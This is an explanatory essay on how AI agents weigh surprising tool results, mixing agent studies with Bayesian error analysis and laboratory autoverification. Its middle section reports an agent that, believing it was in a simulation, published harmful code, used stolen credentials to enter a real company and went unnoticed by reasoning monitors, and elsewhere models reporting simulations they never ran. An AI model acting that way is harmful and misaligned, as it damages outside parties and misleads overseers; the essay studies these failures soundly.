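Engländer and colleagues looked for signs of this in runs where the agent saw the solution but did not use it. They used GLM-4.7 to classify the agent's reaction from its reasoning over the three turns after each sighting. In the few runs missing from this table, the agent planned to use the solution but never did.

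| Agent and task set | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, no plan to use it | Preferred its own approach | Suspected a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
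| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Other results are also evidence against restraint as the explanation. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with a low reasoning budget and 37% with a high one. If the model were avoiding the solution on principle, longer reasoning should not make it use the solution more often. Renaming the file to README.md, which agents routinely open, left the rate at 37.5%. When the researchers interrupted the agent as it found the solution and asked it to reflect on whether anything it had seen could be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%.

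In some runs, the agent may have chosen not to use the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in nearly half of the runs where it didn't use it. It usually gave no reason, but models don't write down every reason they have. The agent may also have taken the request to reflect as permission to use the solution. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b almost never called the command at any reasoning level, though more reasoning should have helped if inattention were the only problem. Still, an agent that finds an answer key and decides not to use it should tell the user, and it is unlikely to do so if its reasoning never mentions the key.

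Engländer and colleagues suspect the habit comes from training. In the successful runs that models learn from, tool returns nearly always fit the plan, so models learn to retrieve expected information and get little training in detecting anything else. Three attempts at further fine-tuning did not raise the rate of use. Giving the agent a dedicated file editor lowered the rate from 17.4% to 11.3% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench, although the agent solved more tasks.

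This habit would also make instrument errors harder to catch. Suppose a maintenance log mentions that someone replaced a sensor on Tuesday. The agent did not ask for that information, but it may be the only clue to why the readings changed that day.

### Expectations that outlast the observation

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) traced what happens inside an agent when it misses something in plain view. Their agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation that describes each room in text. In one example, the agent reads that a knife is on the table in front of it, then reasons that it still needs to find one and goes searching.

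To measure what an agent believed at a given moment, the researchers stopped it and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key was in the box. They compared the scores ℓ that the model gave to the words "yes" and "no" before choosing one:

β(*h*, *q*) = [ℓ_yes(*h*, *q*) − ℓ_no(*h*, *q*)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, *q*) − ℓ_no(∅, *q*)]

Here *h* is everything the agent has done and seen so far, *q* is the question, and ∅ is an empty history. The second bracket removes any lean towards "yes" or "no" that comes from the question's wording alone. The sign of β was then flipped where the true answer was "no", so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

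They applied this to 100 cases in which an agent had overlooked an observation. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero, meaning the agent had no strong opinion. After it acted, but before it saw the outcome, the value was strongly negative. The observation then raised the value slightly, but it stayed below zero. The agent had formed a wrong expectation of what its action would do, and the true report was not enough to correct it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a plain description of the true situation to the history, the value turned positive and the agents completed many more of the tasks. The experiment explains how the failure happens, but it can't show how often, because the researchers chose cases where it had already occurred.

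One proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write down what it expected to see, compare that with what it saw, and rewrite its summary of the situation before it acts. In the method's formulas, the model already has the new observation when it writes down what it expected, so the observation can influence the expectation. DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that already reasoned between actions, improved by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points across three simulations. Small models trained to follow the procedure improved much more. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments.

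In these simulations the observations are always true, so an agent can only gain by believing them. An agent trained this way might also accept readings from a stuck thermometer more readily. Writing down the expectation makes a conflict explicit, which would help with false readings too, but the agent would also need a step for deciding whether its expectation or the observation is wrong.

### Agents in the chemistry laboratory

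The Science News article *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* opens with a YouTuber who asked chatbots what happens to a pen held at both ends when one hand lets go. The chatbots predicted that the free end would drop. He then held the pen level with one hand on live video, and ChatGPT said it had seen the pen "rotate exactly as expected". The article also gives much-quoted figures from a more rigorous study, in which agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of tasks, made unsupported claims in 53%, and used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time".

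*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent identified unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, testing the flame colour and watching for solids to form. In another, it operated a real atomic force microscope. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a change of belief and so on, and linked the steps that depended on one another. In a check of 25 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

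The figures are correct but easy to misread. The 26% is the share of all runs in which the agent revised a belief after a refutation. It is not the share of refutations that agents heeded, and the total includes runs in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise. The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one result unused, and some of those results may not have mattered. This rate was highest, at 82%, in routine work such as running a simulation, which agents often did well, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks such as identifying ions, where they did worse. The 53% refers to hypotheses that the agent stated without designing a test. Agents do leave evidence unused, but these figures do not measure how often that led to a wrong conclusion.

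*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers edited the data that Claude agents had to analyse. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of cells and genes, changed the answers no more than rerunning the agent did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents noticed the loss but mostly gave the same answer, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. The answer often stayed the same even when the researchers reversed the evidence.

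The agents may have been answering from their existing knowledge of biology. If so, those that kept their answer after a reversal could have been right about the world, since the researchers had falsified the data. Their mistake would be presenting that knowledge as a finding from the data. A careful agent would report that the data contradicted what it expected and leave the user to decide which to trust.

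Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that improving only the scaffold (the software and prompts around the model) cannot fix these habits. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in task success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. However, they tested only two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither made the agent record a belief and revisit it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work never explicitly updated a belief, but agents updated beliefs in both directions in every task when the protocol required a hypothesis, a test, the evidence and then a verdict. These recorded updates can still be wrong, but a person can check them.

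### Two chatbots that denied the news

On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the date. The model insisted that it was still 2024. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it accused him of trying to trick it, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*. Its search tool was off. When Karpathy turned it on, the model accepted the date and admitted its mistake, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*.

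Gemini 3 therefore rejected true evidence from a user and accepted it from a tool. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that agents repeated a wrong number far more often when it came from their own code than when a user supplied it. Some caution about the screenshots was reasonable because they are easy to fake, but certainty about the year was unreasonable because a model without a clock or a search tool cannot determine how long ago its training data ended. The Gemini 3 example is a single conversation, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model behaved this way.

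The other episode was on 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity also denied the invasion. Some Slashdot readers asked the same question later that day and got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

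Wired called the errors expected behaviour for models whose training data had ended earlier, in ChatGPT's case in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was more probably in how ChatGPT decided whether to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and might have spent less computing power on it.

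As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, ChatGPT probably never called a tool, so it had no result to reject. In laboratory terms, this was a preanalytical error, like a doctor's failure to order a necessary test. Such errors are hard for a model to catch because it is unlikely to look up an event when it assigns high confidence to the event not having happened.

### Why true news looks false to a model

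A model learns from text that ends at a certain date, its training cutoff. A model whose cutoff came before Maduro's capture was trained on thousands of pages that describe him as president and none that report his arrest. A correct search result reporting the arrest contradicts those pages, just as a false result would.

A correct date can look wrong to a model. If its training data ends in 2024, any text in that data that describes 2026 as the present is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A genuine news page from 2026 resembles those texts more than it resembles the real news in the training data. Reports of dramatic events are even easier to doubt because they also resemble hoaxes.

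But the model would have no record of an arrest in 2026 whether or not it took place, so the missing record is not evidence against it. Developers release models months after their training cutoff and people use them for much longer, so a model should expect the world to have changed in ways it can't predict.

An agent can safely doubt a report that a patient is four metres tall, because human height will not have changed since the agent's training cutoff. It has much less reason to doubt an unfamiliar officeholder, price or software version, which may have changed since then. If it "corrects" a version number to the last one it remembers, it may replace a correct result with an outdated one.

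### Taking the real world for a test

An agent that finds a result unbelievable may conclude that someone staged the situation as a test. This guess is often right, because developers test their models often and the tests can be artificial. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, during a test for political flattery, objected that people don't change their minds that way and added, "I think you're testing me". The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy".

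Developers now track such remarks in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to voice awareness of being evaluated, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes far more serious effects. Anthropic had asked its models, in security exercises, to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. According to the prompt, the setting was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software registry, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security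 company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the code would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated. One reason was that it did not recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections, though those organizations were genuine. Another was that the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

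Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up and the false belief it had caused. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew that account, writing that it should not have inferred so confidently what the model believed from what the model said. It had shown each tool return from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the returns to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. An internal research model in another of the incidents showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%. That model had found some evidence for a simulation, including implausibly fast replies, but it also suggested it might be in a "future-dated" replica of the world.

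Better judgment about the evidence would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5 from publishing the code. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing it, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from using that route. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a consistent tendency to form beliefs against strong evidence should count as an alignment failure, even if the agent acts on them sincerely.

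The belief that everything is a test is dangerous partly because no ordinary observation can disprove it. Mythos 5 took realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation, and when security scanners installed its code, it assumed they were scripted actors. A suspected instrument error is easier to check, because the agent can use the instrument to measure something whose value it already knows.

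Mistaking a real event for a test is also much more harmful than treating a test as real, which usually does little damage. If an agent monitoring a cold store sees the temperature climb to 25 °C and decides that this must be a drill, the stock spoils. Security exercises are harder, because an agent that never accepted that it was in a simulation could not take part. The prompts in these incidents never stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic added a reminder of this limit to replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if it had come three turns earlier.

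A second AI model may not catch the mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated. The problem also affected OpenAI, which disclosed in August that its models had reached the public internet during exercises run by the same outside partner, after being told they had no access.

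In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Those two models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

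## Calculating how much doubt a result deserves

An agent needs three numbers to work out how likely a result is to be wrong:

- *e*, the error rate, is the share of all the instrument's results that are wrong.
- *p*(*x*) is the chance that the instrument returns the value *x* when it works. It depends on how common *x* is among the things the agent looks up or measures.
- *q*(*x*) is the chance that the instrument returns *x* when it errs. It depends on how the instrument fails.

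The value *x* can reach the agent in two ways. Either the instrument errs and returns *x*, with probability *e*·*q*(*x*), or it works and the true value is *x*, with probability (1 − *e*)·*p*(*x*). Once the agent has seen *x*, the probability of an error is the share that errors contribute to the total:

P(error | *x*) = *e*·*q*(*x*) / (*e*·*q*(*x*) + (1 − *e*)·*p*(*x*))

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to read as odds:

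P(error | *x*) / P(correct | *x*) = [*e* / (1 − *e*)] × [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

The factor with *e* is the doubt that any result from this instrument deserves. The ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) raises or lowers that doubt for the particular value *x*.

Suppose an agent looks up business accounts at a bank, and one balance comes back as zero. Only 1 account in 100,000 is empty. The banking software returns a wrong balance once in 1,000 lookups, and 1 in 20 of those wrong balances is zero, because a failed lookup often leaves the field at its starting value of zero. In 100 million lookups, the software would return 100,000 wrong balances, including 5,000 zeros. The other 99.9 million balances would be correct, and 999 of them would be zero. Errors therefore account for 5,000 of the 5,999 zeros, so the zero the agent received is about 83% likely to be wrong.

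At another bank, the software errs only once in a million lookups. In 100 million lookups, it would make 100 errors, 5 of which would read zero, while about 1,000 accounts would really be empty. The same zero balance is therefore only about 0.5% likely to be wrong, so it is no longer implausible, even though it is just as surprising as before.

### Improbable results that deserve no extra doubt

Now suppose the agent looks up the winning number in a seven-digit lottery, using a tool that errs once in 1,000 lookups, and gets 4081736. Like every other number, this one had a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. If the tool's errors are equally likely to produce any number, an error also had a 1 in 10 million chance of producing this one. The ratio of *q* to *p* is 1, so although the number was unlikely to win, the chance that the result is wrong is still only 1 in 1,000, the tool's usual error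 rate.

The number 0000000 is as likely to win as any other, but it deserves far more doubt if the tool returns zeros when a lookup fails. If 1 in 20 errors produces 0000000, that result is 99.8% likely to be wrong. An eight-digit result is certainly wrong, because winning numbers have seven digits.

The same reasoning applies to measurements. A thermometer reading of 3.742 °C is less probable than one of 3.7 °C because it has more decimal places. The extra digits usually reduce *p* and *q* by the same factor, so they don't change how much doubt the reading deserves.

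### Hume, Price and Laplace

Philosophers worked through the lottery problem while arguing about whether to believe witnesses. In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Bayes' theorem after Bayes died, replied in 1767. Earman reprints the exchange in *Hume's Abject Failure* and uses the theorem to test both arguments.

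Price pointed out that people accept very improbable reports all the time, and are right to. Any particular lottery result is very improbable, yet people believe an ordinary report of it. He concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He also noticed that people would hesitate to believe a report that number 1 was the first drawn, but would believe the same report about number 1,500. The two results are equally likely, so *p* in the rule is the same for both, but *q* is higher for number 1 because it makes a better story and someone is more likely to invent it.

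But Price also applied his conclusion to cases where it fails. He imagined a witness who is wrong one time in ten and reports that someone drew the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. Price thought the report was still 90% likely to be true. If the witness mistakes one white ball in ten for a black one, the report is only about 8% likely to be true, because a white ball is far more likely to be drawn than the black one.

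The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the difference in 1814. In each of his cases, a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports an outcome that had a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| Report | *q* | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| Number 79 won, from a witness with no reason to prefer it | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| Number 79 won, from a witness who has bet on it and names it in one of every nine lies | 111 in 1,000 | 7.5% |
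| Someone drew the one white ball from an urn with 999 black ones | 999 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the lottery, a mistaken witness could name any of 999 wrong numbers, so a false report of 79 in particular is rare. In the urn, a witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white", so every such error produces the same surprising result. Earman concludes that reports of miracles may resemble either case, depending on the details.

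Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, traces Hume's mistake to the same source. Hume compared the probability of the event with the probability that the witness is wrong in any way. That works for a medical test with only two possible results, and Millican credits Hume with seeing that a positive test is less credible when the disease is rare. But it leads people to reject sound reports of lottery results. In Millican's corrected version, a report can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that same event is less probable than the event itself.

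A rare result deserves more doubt when an error could easily have produced it, as is the case with many tool returns. If an agent asks whether a customer has died and the tool can answer only yes or no, any error about a living customer produces the rare answer, yes. A particular long order number deserves less doubt because few errors would produce that exact number.

In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew distinguishes results that are improbable because they are specific from results that are improbable "by type". A report that a neighbour was walking an elephant named Daisy should reduce trust in the person who made it, because that type of event is unlikely. A report of a collie named Daisy should not, because it is specific but ordinary.

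Even when a report is probably wrong, it is still evidence. McGrew imagines a lottery with 100 tickets and two independent witnesses, each right 75% of the time. The first says that number 1 won, which leaves number 2 with a chance of 1 in 396. The second then says that number 2 won. This second report has only a 43% chance of being right, but it raises the chance that number 2 won from 1 in 396 to 43%. Similarly, the zero balance at the first bank is probably wrong, but an agent that discarded it would lose its best clue, because it raises the chance that the account is empty from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 6.

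### Why most alarms can be false

The rule also applies to an automatic check that flags doubtful results. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged results that are in fact wrong. If *s* is the share of wrong results that the check flags, and *f* the share of correct results that it flags by mistake, then:

positive predictive value = *e*·*s* / (*e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*)

The same formula applies with "the check raised a flag" in place of the value *x*. If 100 of 100,000 results are wrong, a check that flags 90% of the wrong results and 1% of the correct ones will flag 90 wrong results and 999 correct ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are false, although the check is good by most standards. For half the alarms to be genuine, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,100 correct results.

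Programs that look for invented references in research papers face this problem. The company GPTZero found such references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, and some conferences now screen submissions automatically. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested language models and other checkers on a collection in which about 54% of the references were invented or contained planted mistakes. The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value that their measured rates would produce if only 1 reference in 100 were bad.

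| Checker | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Predictive value, 54% bad | Predictive value, 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 87% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 1% |
| Database program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 97% | 21% |

In a set of mostly sound references, a flag from Sonnet 4.6 would nearly always be wrong, although a developer who saw only the results on the test collection would think it was nearly always right. The combination in the last row does much better, but Kim and colleagues developed the database program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit.

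Letting a model search for itself did not solve the problem. With access to bibliographic databases, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the bad references, up from 83.7% without access, but it also flagged 47.8% of the good ones, up from 41.1%. It tended to flag a reference after a single search found no match. Real papers that are missing from a database also produce empty searches, so *p* for an empty search is much higher than the model's behaviour implied.

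### When a check is worth its cost

A low positive predictive value does not make a check useless, because checking may be cheap and mistakes expensive. Suppose that an agent will act on a result unless it checks first, that acting on a wrong result causes a loss *L*, and that a check costs *C* and always reveals an error. Acting at once loses P(error | *x*) × *L* on average, while checking costs *C*. The agent should therefore check when

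P(error | *x*) × *L* > *C*

or, equivalently, when the probability of error exceeds *C*/*L*.

Suppose a zero balance triggers a letter to the customer, and a mistaken letter costs the bank £200. If looking up the balance in a second system costs 10 pence, the agent should check any balance with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. That includes the zero from the more reliable software, even though that zero is 99.5% likely to be right. If the agent only needs a rough total for thousands of accounts, one wrong balance may cost a fraction of a penny, and even 83% doubt would not justify a check.

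An agent can use the same comparison to decide whether false alarms are acceptable. In the example with 1,089 flagged results, a follow-up lookup at 10 pence each would cost £109 and prevent 90 mistakes, worth £18,000 at £200 each. If an employee had to examine every flag at £20 each, the reviews would cost £21,780, more than the mistakes themselves. Kim and colleagues expect people to review every flagged reference, so they treat the rate of false alarms as the main limit on using these checkers.

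The rule needs two adjustments. First, an agent can drop a doubtful result without checking it, which causes a loss *M* if the result was correct. Without a check, the agent would use or drop the result, whichever has the smaller expected loss, so a check can save at most the smaller of P(error | *x*) × *L* and P(correct | *x*) × *M*. Second, checks miss some errors, and a check that catches only a share *s* of errors prevents only that share of the loss. For example, repeating a query with the wrong customer number won't catch any error caused by that number.

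*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a version of this rule to test language models. An agent has to find a prize worth 1 in one of several boxes. It can open a box to look, which multiplies its eventual reward by a number γ between 0 and 1, or commit to a box immediately. The agent should commit when its probability for a box exceeds γ. With two boxes, one look shows where the prize is and reduces the reward by 1 − γ, so this is the rule above with *L* = 1 and *C* = 1 − γ. Even small models could make this trade-off in the box game, but models struggled to make it in two more realistic tasks without help.

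### Whether agents can do the arithmetic

Current models can apply Bayes' theorem if they are allowed to reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the results of experiments on an invented protein and asked which of eight invented classes it belonged to. The prompt stated the starting probabilities and exactly how likely each result was for each class, so the correct probabilities could be calculated. Without reasoning, models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points too low. With reasoning, their answers were nearly exact, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

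A harder version required a computer simulation. Models recognized this but could not carry one out by reasoning alone, and some reported the output of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal calculation.

The models' stated probabilities were less dependable across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues looked for sets of bets that would win money from the model whatever happened. Such bets exist only if the model's probabilities contradict one another, as when it gives 60% and 50% to two events that cannot both happen. Most sets of answers contained such contradictions when they asked each question in a new chat. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent should therefore estimate *e*, *p* and *q* in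 the same conversation and leave the multiplication to a program.

But the protein task supplied every number the models needed. Finding the numbers is harder.

### Where the numbers can come from

An agent can estimate *e* from its logs, but they mostly record obvious failures. A service that answers 99.9% of requests can still give wrong answers, and its documentation may not state how often this happens. To measure that rate, someone has to compare a random sample of results with the truth, including results that looked normal. If *n* checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so it takes about 3,000 checks without an error to show that a tool errs less than once in 1,000 calls. The error count should include the agent's own mistakes in using the tool, such as looking up the wrong customer.

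A rate can also come from a judgment about the source. Singh (2026) built a memory for agents that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' theorem, described in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* On three ordinary conversations from a standard benchmark, the memory was no more accurate than keeping the latest value, because the conversations rarely contained contradictory information from unreliable sources. On a test full of contradictions and outdated statements, the memory was given an estimate of each statement's reliability and scored 100, while keeping the latest value scored 67.

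Singh first estimated a statement's reliability from its wording, counting hesitant statements for less than firm ones. This was easy to exploit, since a false statement in confident language received a reliability of 0.96. He then limited each statement's reliability to the level its source had earned, however confident it sounded. With this limit, a flood of false statements from an untrusted source never changed the stored fact, while with simpler methods it always did. The defence fails if a trusted tool passes on an untrusted claim as its own. Tracking where each claim came from would prevent this, but Singh's system does not yet do so.

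Telling a model the error rate is not enough. Yang and colleagues found that reliability labels on web search results only partly fixed the problem. The surrounding software could instead apply the rule itself and hold the result for a check.

The best evidence for *q* is a record of past faults. Tools tend to fail in a few characteristic ways, such as returning zero, repeating the last value, or giving an amount in pence instead of pounds, and their documentation sometimes lists the codes they use for missing data. Singh's formula treats all wrong values as equally likely, as in the lottery, so it would overestimate the probability that a value is correct when a tool often returns that value by mistake. A source's motives matter too, as with Laplace's witness who had bet on number 79. A manufacturer is likely to say on its website that its product is the best on the market, whether or not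 it is.

Past results are a good source for *p* if enough of them are known to be correct. They should come from similar situations, since a shop that almost never has a day without sales may have one every Christmas. Without such a record, the agent has to rely on its own knowledge.

These estimates can be rough. If the true share of empty accounts at the first bank were ten times higher or lower than 1 in 100,000, the probability of error would be 33% or 98% instead of 83%. In all three cases, the agent should check before sending the letter.

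### When the agent's expectations are wrong

A rough estimate doesn't help if it is wrong by a factor of thousands. Price retold a story from the philosopher John Locke about a king of Siam who refused to believe that water freezes in Europe. The king had only lived in a hot country, and he assumed his experience applied to places he had never seen. A model can make the same mistake about events that happen after its training data ends.

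Suppose an agent looks up the latest version of a program and gets a number it has never seen. The tool is wrong once in 100 lookups, and 1 in 1,000 of its errors would produce this number. If the agent thinks the chance of this being the current version is 1 in 100,000, it will calculate about a 50% chance that the tool is wrong. But if the version came out after the agent's training and the chance was really 1 in 5, the probability of error is about 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the first calculation uses an outdated estimate of how likely the version was.

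The same outdated *p* that makes the agent doubt a true result also makes it too trusting of old information. If the tool returns the last version the agent remembers, perhaps from an old copy of a web page, the agent will see a familiar number and accept it, even though it is now wrong.

Kim and colleagues found this kind of excessive doubt in most of the language models they tested. The models were more likely to wrongly flag real papers if the papers were published after the models' training cutoff. Stating the cutoff in the prompt reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the models declined to give a verdict.

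Overconfidence does the most damage when *p* is zero. The formula then gives a 100% chance of error, however reliable the instrument is, and no number of further reports can change it. Price warned against this kind of certainty with a die that has landed on the same face a million times, since even that record does not prove that it will do so again. An agent can protect itself by reserving some probability, *w*, for the possibility that the world has changed:

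*p*(*x*) = (1 − *w*)·*p*_old(*x*) + *w*·*p*_new(*x*)

Here *p*_old is what the agent expects from its training, and *p*_new spreads probability over the values a change could have produced. If the agent allows a 10% chance that there is a newer version, and a 1 in 50 chance that a newer version would have this number, its estimate of the chance of error falls from 50% to about 0.5%. The reserve should be large for prices and software, and tiny for human height.

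The agent can use its own checks to tell whether the reserve is large enough. If values that it expects once in 1,000 results appear once in 50, and independent checks keep confirming them, *p* is too narrow and the agent should widen it. This works only if the system records the outcomes of its checks, including those that confirmed a surprising result.

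## Checking a result against limits and related values

Laboratories don't estimate three probabilities for every specimen, and an agent can't do so for every tool result. Fixed rules can handle most cases instead. A plausibility check tests, without repeating the measurement, whether a result could be true. The simplest kind, a limit check, tests whether a single value lies inside a permitted range. A consistency check tests whether values that must be related agree.

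Laboratories run these checks by computer, which is called autoverification. The computer releases a result to the doctor if it passes every rule and otherwise holds it for a staff member.

### How the computer decides on one result

Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, set out the rules for laboratories in Croatia. Suppose an analyser reports a potassium of 7.4 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), when about 3.5 to 5 is normal. The computer checks the following:

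1. **Patient data.** The patient's age and sex must be on file, because normal values often depend on them.
2. **Instrument flags.** The analyser attaches a message if it detects a clot, too little blood, an expired chemical or a fault in its own parts. Any message that could affect the result stops the release.
3. **Specimen damage.** The analyser estimates how much the sample contains of three things that disturb measurements: the contents of burst red blood cells, the yellow pigment bilirubin, and fat. Burst cells spill potassium, so they could explain the 7.4.
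4. **Limits.** Each laboratory sets its own range for automatic release. It can use the analyser's measurement range (the span over which the analyser has been shown to measure accurately), the range found in healthy people, or the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of past results.
5. **Critical values.** These are results that need urgent medical attention. A member of staff checks them and reports them to the doctor immediately.
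6. **The previous result.** A delta check compares the new value with the patient's last one.

Laboratories can add consistency checks and a rule that stops the release of all results when the analyser mismeasures a control sample with a known value. Failing any one rule is enough to hold a result.

Unlike the other rules, the rule on critical values applies even to results that are almost certainly right. So much depends on these values that a small chance of error justifies a check.

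Related results can then suggest what went wrong. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish university hospital's rules, which include alerts for two common kinds of spoiled specimen. The table combines rules from both sources.

| Related results | The computer holds them if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugated and total bilirubin | Conjugated exceeds total | A part cannot exceed the whole |
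| Albumin and total protein | Albumin is under 25% or over 100% of the total | Albumin is one of the proteins |
| AST and ALT, two liver enzymes | AST is under a quarter of ALT or over four times as high | The two usually rise together |
| TSH and free T4 | Both are above normal, or both below | High T4 normally suppresses TSH |
| Potassium, calcium, magnesium and the enzyme ALP | Potassium is over 7 mmol/L, with calcium under 8 mg/dL, magnesium under 1.2 mg/dL or ALP under 50 U/L | EDTA from another tube may have got in |
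| Glucose, potassium and burst cells | Glucose is under 40 mg/dL and potassium over 6 mmol/L, with few burst cells | The tube probably stood too long, and the blood cells used up glucose and leaked potassium |

Only some of these rules prove an error when violated. If conjugated bilirubin clearly exceeds total bilirubin, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. If TSH and T4 are both high, a measurement may be wrong, or the patient may have a rare disorder of the gland that makes TSH.

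### What the rules release and what they miss

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically verifies five thyroid tests at a Beijing hospital, built using 1.2 million past results. It uses twelve instrument flags, a permitted range for each test, a delta check and ten logical rules. One rule holds a specimen if TSH and any of the four thyroid hormone results are both low. In three months of routine use, the system released 75.2% of 57,488 specimens. After the laboratory adjusted the limits, it released 77.8%, and the median time to a result was 89 minutes, down from 122.

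To look for missed errors, two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the system had released in a trial, and they would have released all 151 too. The true rate of missed errors could still be about 2% (3/151), or about 90 of the 4,540. The technologists judged the same numbers as the computer, so a normal-looking result from the wrong patient would have passed both. The trial shows that the rules agree with experts, which is weaker than showing that the released results were right.

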